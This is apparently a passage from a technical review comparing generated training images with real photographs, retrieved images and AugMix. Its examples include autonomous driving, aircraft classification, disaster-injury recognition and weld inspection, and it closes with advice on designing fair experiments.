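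The models were tested in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model plans three seconds ahead from positions along a recorded drive, and a program checks the plan for collisions. The plan does not affect the model's next input. In a closed-loop test, the model drives through a simulated scene, and its decisions affect what happens next. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, comfort and the share of the route completed.

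| Model and test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, open-loop collisions | 19.3% | 17.6% | 18.1% | 17.0% | 16.9% |
| VAD, open-loop collisions | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 19.5% |
| DiffusionDrive, open-loop collisions | 19.1% | 17.9% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| UniAD, closed-loop score | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD, closed-loop score | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
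| DiffusionDrive, closed-loop score | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

The open-loop rows are for new adversarial scenes. All three models had the fewest collisions there with the 100% version, but the reduction was at most an eighth. Collisions in the original test scenes, already rare, also became slightly rarer. The 100% version slightly reduced collisions on scenes from the two earlier methods as well, though UniAD's rate on one of them fell only from 21.3% to 21.2%.

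In the closed-loop test, the models did best with an adversarial data share of 25% or 50%. A drop in comfort may help to explain this for UniAD, whose comfort score fell from 0.81 with no adversarial data to 0.40 with a 75% share. That would fit a model that has learned to overpredict danger and so brakes or swerves too often. With a 100% share, UniAD also did worse at avoiding collisions than with none, even though it had the fewest collisions in the open-loop test. The comfort scores of VAD and DiffusionDrive stayed high at every share, so their results need another explanation.

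Chance may explain this result, since the closed-loop test had only ten scenes and the team trained each version once. VAD's best score of 0.245 is also less impressive given that the published model scored 0.214 without fine-tuning. The U-shaped error curve that Shidani and colleagues derived suggests that the best share is somewhere in the middle, but ten scenes are too few to locate it. The clearer finding is that a mixture can score better in open-loop tests on adversarial scenes yet produce a model that drives worse.

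### Rare scenes at a fleet operator

Companies with driverless cars on the road also generate hard scenes. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generator based on Genie 3, a general video model from its sister company Google DeepMind. Waymo (2026) shows simulated drives out of a fire and along a tropical street covered in snow. In others, the car meets an elephant, a car-sized tumbleweed, or a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The generator produces moving 3D point clouds as well as video.

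Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses these worlds to train its driving system on unusual situations. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes the company's explanation that Genie 3's training on a huge and varied collection of videos lets the company explore situations its own cars have never encountered.

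Waymo's generator learned about elephants from other people's videos, so it mostly saves Waymo from having to record an elephant on a road itself. Dream4Drive, by contrast, takes both its scenes and its objects from nuScenes.

In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) rate generative AI as good for control and cost but poor for accuracy and for coverage of rare events. They rate real driving higher for rare events, though still only middling. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Waymo's elephant scene shows that a generator can produce very rare scenes on request. But someone has to think of the scene first, and real traffic also produces events that nobody would have thought to request. Reis and colleagues conclude that collecting real data remains indispensable, partly because generators depend on it, and propose that cars select which moments to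 record while driving.

Waymo's experience can't show how far generated scenes replace real driving, because the company has so much of both. By the time of the announcement, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions more in simulation. If the system handles a wrong-way truck correctly, it could have learned to do so from the generated truck or from the many odd situations in the real recordings. To find out, Waymo would have to train on far fewer real miles, with and without the generated scenes.

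## Comparisons: generated examples against simpler alternatives

Even if generated scenes let a company train on fewer miles of real driving, generating them might not be the best use of effort. A developer could instead search existing collections for relevant photographs or apply simple edits to images it already has. Both take little effort, so generated examples should have to outperform them.

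### Retrieving the generator's own training images

An image generator learns what things look like from its training images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that a fair test compares generated images with the relevant part of that training set. Earlier studies had often compared generated images of the required classes with a general collection of real ones. In one, a model trained on Stable Diffusion images of the required classes beat a model trained on all of LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. The advantage could have come from choosing the right classes rather than from generating the images.

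The argument rests on a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If $D$ is the collection, $G$ a set of images generated from it and $T$ whatever the classifier has to learn, then

$$I(T;G)\le I(T;D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing a collection can't add information to it.

A language model wrote captions for every class, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from them. To build the comparison set, a program searched LAION-2B for captions containing the class name, or for images and captions that CLIP rated as similar to it. The team filtered both sets the same way, keeping the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class name. They also removed retrieved images that appeared in the test sets, then fine-tuned a CLIP network on each set separately.

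The tasks were ImageNet, textures, aircraft models, car models and flower species. Generated images helped most on aircraft. The table shows accuracy after the team also trained a linear classifier on the network's features, using the task's own labelled photographs.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
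| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

One retrieved photograph was thus worth about 33 generated images. Adding generated images to the 139,000 retrieved ones lowered accuracy. On the other four tasks, retrieved images also did at least as well as the same number of generated ones. Without the extra linear classifier, generated images lowered accuracy on ImageNet, cars and flowers. Burg, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Image retrieval outperforms diffusion models on data augmentation* that retrieval worked better than diffusion models, even those adapted to the target data.

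The experiments are more convincing than the inequality. The CLIP network had already trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images contained nothing new for it either, yet they raised its accuracy by 17.8 points. A model doesn't learn everything in its training data, and showing it the right part again can help a lot. In principle, generated images could help in the same way.

### Why the generated images did worse

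Geng and colleagues saw that some generated images had blurred edges or other artefacts, and some showed their subject incorrectly. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number of engines or wheels.

To separate the effects of the generator's artefacts from those of wrong content, the team added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduces the artefacts but leaves the content mostly intact. On aircraft, even the weakest treatment lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until the noise reached half its maximum strength. At that strength, the treated photographs were still better training data than fully generated images, so wrong content must explain part of the gap.

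These results come from early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were the only modern text-to-image generators with public training data at the time. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found that newer generators make worse training data, even though they follow prompts better. The team tested thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 on 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 images per class. When the prompts were plain class names, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to be less accurate on real photographs. Average precision also fell in a smaller object detection test, from 20.2 after training on real images to 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.5 with images from Flux-dev, released in 2024.

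The newer generators seem to produce a narrow range of attractive pictures. Detailed captions of real photographs widened the range and raised accuracy, but did little to improve textures and other fine detail. Diffusion models work on compressed images, and the compression itself removes some of that detail. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and restored real photographs, a classifier trained on them scored about 70% instead of 73.0%. When the images contained only fine detail, compressing and restoring them lowered accuracy from 51.6% to about 37.5%.

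### Scenes that nobody has photographed

Retrieval can only find pictures that exist. Geng and colleagues expect generated images to be most useful for combinations that are rare or absent in the collection. A generator trained on many pictures of dragonflies and of teacups may be able to produce a dragonfly on a teacup. The inequality doesn't rule this out. The collection contains both parts, but a classifier trained on it may fail to combine them. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that models without a generative component have difficulty with new combinations, and presents this as a reason to train them on generated images.

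*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) comes close to a direct test of generated images against retrieved ones. Its method trains a classifier on extra images that show misleading attributes, such as a typical background, so that it relies less on those attributes. Generated images raised accuracy more, probably because the generator could supply exactly the attributes needed.

In *SynGallery* (2026), the missing pictures are viewpoints. Museums have studio photographs of their paintings, but visitors photograph them on a wall and from an angle. With 12,403 training images in each case, rendered gallery views scored 73.5 at recognising paintings and the studio photographs they were made from scored 67.2. The renderer contributed knowledge of perspective that the photographs lacked. (Visitors' snapshots retrieved from the web might have done better still.)

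A generator's ability to draw new combinations of properties, such as shape and colour, needs its own test. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) trains generators on some combinations and tests them on the others. Separate classifiers check whether each requested property appears in the picture. The hardest requests differ in two properties from everything in the training set. This test is much harder to run on a commercial generator, because outsiders don't know which combinations were in its training data.

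Retrieval is also impossible when the collection is private, and it helps little when the collection doesn't cover the subject. Geng and colleagues cite a medical study in which Stable Diffusion, adapted to real medical images, produced better training data than a search of LAION.

### AugMix, a nearly free baseline

The other cheap alternative is to edit the real images already at hand. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combine ordinary edits at random:

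1. Make three copies of the image $x$ and apply a random chain of one to three edits to each, such as a rotation or a reduction in the number of colours.
2. Blend the three results with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend that mixture with the original image, using another random weight $m$.

The new image is

$$\tilde x=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th chain of edits. With $m=0.4$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it consists of 40% original image and 30%, 18% and 12% of the three edited copies. The blending matters because a long chain of edits can ruin an image, while a single edit adds little variety. An extra loss term rewards the classifier for giving the original and two such mixtures similar probabilities. It resembles the second term of TRADES, but with random edits instead of worst-case ones.

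On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error of four networks was 29.0% with standard training, 27.2% with adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 55.6%, 55.2% and 38.3%. The researchers excluded all edits that resembled the test corruptions from AugMix. Unlike adversarial training, AugMix adds little to training time.

### Simulated injuries

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compared generators with AugMix where real images are very scarce. The classifier is part of a robot system that looks for injured people after a disaster. The photographs show actors and medical manikins with make-up wounds, in varied light and from many angles. After discarding unclear pictures, the team had 362 images of 211 subjects.

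The five tasks were to recognise severe bleeding, head injuries, torso injuries, arm wounds or amputations, and leg wounds or amputations. A frozen pre-trained vision model, DINOv2, turned each image into features, and a small network learned to classify them. The training set contained about 70% of the subjects, and the test set contained the rest. Each method expanded the training set to 2,000 images per class.

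The team tried seven generators. StyleGAN2, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, and DreamBooth learned from the training images and generated new ones. Img2Img, Img2Img combined with DreamBooth, and IP-Adapter each produced variations of one real image at a time. OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 used only text prompts.

The score is macro-recall, the share of images the classifier gets right in each class, averaged over the classes. When it trained on the real images alone, the classifier always gave the same answer, which scores 50% with two classes and 33% with three. Repeating the real images until the classes were equal in size raised the score to 63.1% for bleeding, 67.7% for the torso and 60.8% for the legs. Images from gpt-image-1.5 gave the best result for bleeding, 82.5%, but only 47.0% for the torso and 40.7% for the legs, both about 20 points below repetition.

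None of the generators beat AugMix consistently. The team repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 trained end to end, and the table shows how many points each generator gained or lost relative to AugMix.

| Generator | Bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
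| StyleGAN2 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |
| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | +6.7 |
| Img2Img | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |

On average, the three methods that vary a real image did better than AugMix, a better result than the paper's conclusion suggests. But two of these averages each depend on a single task. Without the head-injury task, IP-Adapter's lead shrinks to 0.3 points, and without the leg task, Img2Img falls behind AugMix. Img2Img with DreamBooth has the most consistent results.

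Chance could account for much of this. Each test set had only about 110 images, and some injuries were rare. If a two-class task has ten test images of the rarer class, classifying one more of them correctly raises macro-recall by 5 points. The paper's error bars include variation from repeated generation but not from the choice of test subjects, because every run used the same split. The choice of classifier also matters a lot: for bleeding, the images from gpt-image-1.5 gave the best score with DINOv2 and the worst with ResNet-50. The team used standard settings for every generator, and more tuning might have helped some of them.

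### Easier than the real thing

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the generated images were hard. They picked about 50 good images from each of five generators and tested classifiers trained on real images with AugMix. Recall was between 11% and 45% higher on the generated images than on matched real ones. The generated images were therefore easier than real ones, although training on hard examples calls for harder images. The generated wounds were mostly clean, well lit and typical, whereas real photographs often show dirt, shadow or an awkward angle.

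Part of the difference may come from how the team chose the images, since people looking for clear, correctly labelled pictures tend to pick easy ones. Img2Img also starts from photographs the classifiers were trained on. But Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet without picking images by hand. Classifiers trained on real photographs did well on generated images, while those trained on generated images did poorly on real photographs.

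Unlike the generator in Deliberate Practice, none of the seven generators received feedback from the classifier. The study therefore shows that images generated without such feedback tend to be easy, but it does not test whether feedback would have helped.

Adding the hand-picked images to the real ones, with AugMix applied to both, gave mixed results. Images from Img2Img improved results over AugMix alone on four of the five tasks, but images from DreamBooth worsened them on four. Adding more generated images didn't reliably help either. In tests with three generators, the best ratio was one, two or five generated images per real one, never ten.

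### Welds, with more real images

A generator may need more than 362 images to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on about 20,000 photographs of welds, which the classifier had to sort into good and defective. They gave AugMix and five generators 500 real images per class and again expanded the set to 2,000.

| Training images per class | Macro-recall |
|---|---|
| 2,000 real | 77.5% |
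| 500 real, expanded with AugMix | 80.5% |
| 500 real, expanded with Img2Img | 77.8% |
| 500 real, expanded with the other four generators | 75.4% to 77.2% |

AugMix again scored highest. More surprisingly, it did better with 500 real images per class than the classifier trained on 2,000 real images alone, and all the generators came within about 2 points of that classifier. The paper reports no score for the 500 images alone, so the comparison does not establish whether these methods made up for removing three-quarters of the real images. The other 1,500 images per class may have added little, because the photographs show only about 4,000 different welds. A fairer comparison would also apply AugMix to the 2,000 real images.

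### What the effort costs

Collecting injury photographs with manikins and make-up yielded 8 to 16 usable images per session of about four hours, so 362 images would take between 90 and 180 hours. Each generator the team ran on its own machines produced at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 GPU-hours, with hardly any human work.

Generating an image takes far less effort than photographing one. But 48 hours of photography would yield 96 to 192 real images, up to half as many as the whole dataset, and they would include the dirt and bad light that the generated images lacked. The team didn't test how much these extra photographs would help. AugMix takes almost no effort, so generated images, though easy to make, are worth making only if they add to the benefit of AugMix.

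### Other fields with few images

*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) used even less data to train its generators. The team trained three types from scratch on ten images per class, then trained classifiers only on the generated images and tested them on real ones. On retinal scans with four classes, the classifiers did little better than guessing. On abdominal CT scans with eleven classes, classifiers trained on images from two of the generators reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. The generators also partly memorised their training images, which is a privacy risk with medical scans. The paper doesn't compare these classifiers with ones trained directly on the 40 or 110 real images, so even the 60% may not be an improvement over using the real images alone.

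*ChimeraLoRA* (2026) compares training on four real images per class with training on those images plus 500 generated ones per class, made with a pre-trained generator. Adding the generated images lowered accuracy with many existing methods but raised it with the paper's own method. *Retrieval-enriched zero-shot image classification in low-resource domains* (2024) describes a problem that may explain the failures. In unusual fields, generated images tend either to be nearly identical to the originals or to break the rules of the field, for instance by changing what the picture means.

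A method can greatly outperform other generators without outperforming simple edits. *Beyond Objects* (2025) raised accuracy on classes with few examples to 52.2%, from 44.1% with an earlier generation method, but this gain doesn't show how either method compares with simple edits.

### Robustness after training on generated images

Accuracy on clean photographs may also hide a weakness. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested models that other teams had trained on real or generated images. Most of the comparisons are uneven because the models differ in training method and amount of data. Fan and colleagues' CLIP models are easier to compare, and the table shows the versions trained on 371 million images. The middle columns give the share of clean accuracy that each model kept on corrupted images and under a weak attack of 1/255 per pixel. Calibration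 error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Kept under corruption | Kept under attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 66% | 52% | 12% | 0.14 |
| Generated | 55% | 31% | 4% | 0.16 |
| Real and generated | 66% | 52% | 12% | 0.11 |

The model trained on generated images started out less accurate and lost a larger share of its accuracy. Singh and colleagues recommend mixing real and generated images for robustness. In this comparison, the mixture improved calibration but did no better than real images alone under corruption or attack.

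Models trained on generated images tended to rely more on shape and less on texture. Researchers had expected this to help with corrupted images, but the models did worse on them, so relying on shape doesn't seem to be enough. One suspected reason is that real collections already contain noisy and blurred photographs, while generated images are too clean. If so, simple edits to the generated images might fix much of the problem.

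### Designing a fair comparison

Suppose a developer has 500 labelled photographs and wants to know whether to generate hard examples. A convincing study would train the same network on each of these sets:

- the 500 photographs, repeated where necessary to balance the classes;
- the 500 with AugMix or similarly strong edits;
- the 500 plus real photographs retrieved from a large collection;
- the 500 plus ordinary generated images;
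- the 500 plus generated hard examples;
- 1,000 and 2,000 labelled photographs, if the developer can get them.

The retrieved, ordinary generated and hard generated sets need the same edits as the second set, because otherwise a gain might disappear once the developer uses those edits. They should also be equal in size and go through the same filter. The difference in results between hard and ordinary generated images then measures the value of hardness, and the difference between ordinary generated and retrieved images measures the value of the generator. Results from the larger labelled sets show how much extra real data would give the same gain. If the generator's training images are secret, the retrieved images can come from another large collection, such as a driverless-car company's own recordings.

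Every network should get the same number of updates and the same amount of tuning. In Zeng and colleagues' work on Dream4Drive, for example, most of the apparent gain disappeared once the comparison detector had trained for just as long.

The test images must be real, as *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* stresses. They must not be used for training, for choosing prompts or failures to target, or for deciding when to stop. Pictures of the same person, weld or street should all be in either the training set or the test set, and retrieved images should be checked for copies of test images.

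The test set also has to be large enough to detect the gain. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points with 110 independent test images and 1 point with 1,600. Many of the gains reported for generated images are smaller than 3.8 points, so where real images are scarce, as with injury photographs, a developer may need to use most new ones for testing.
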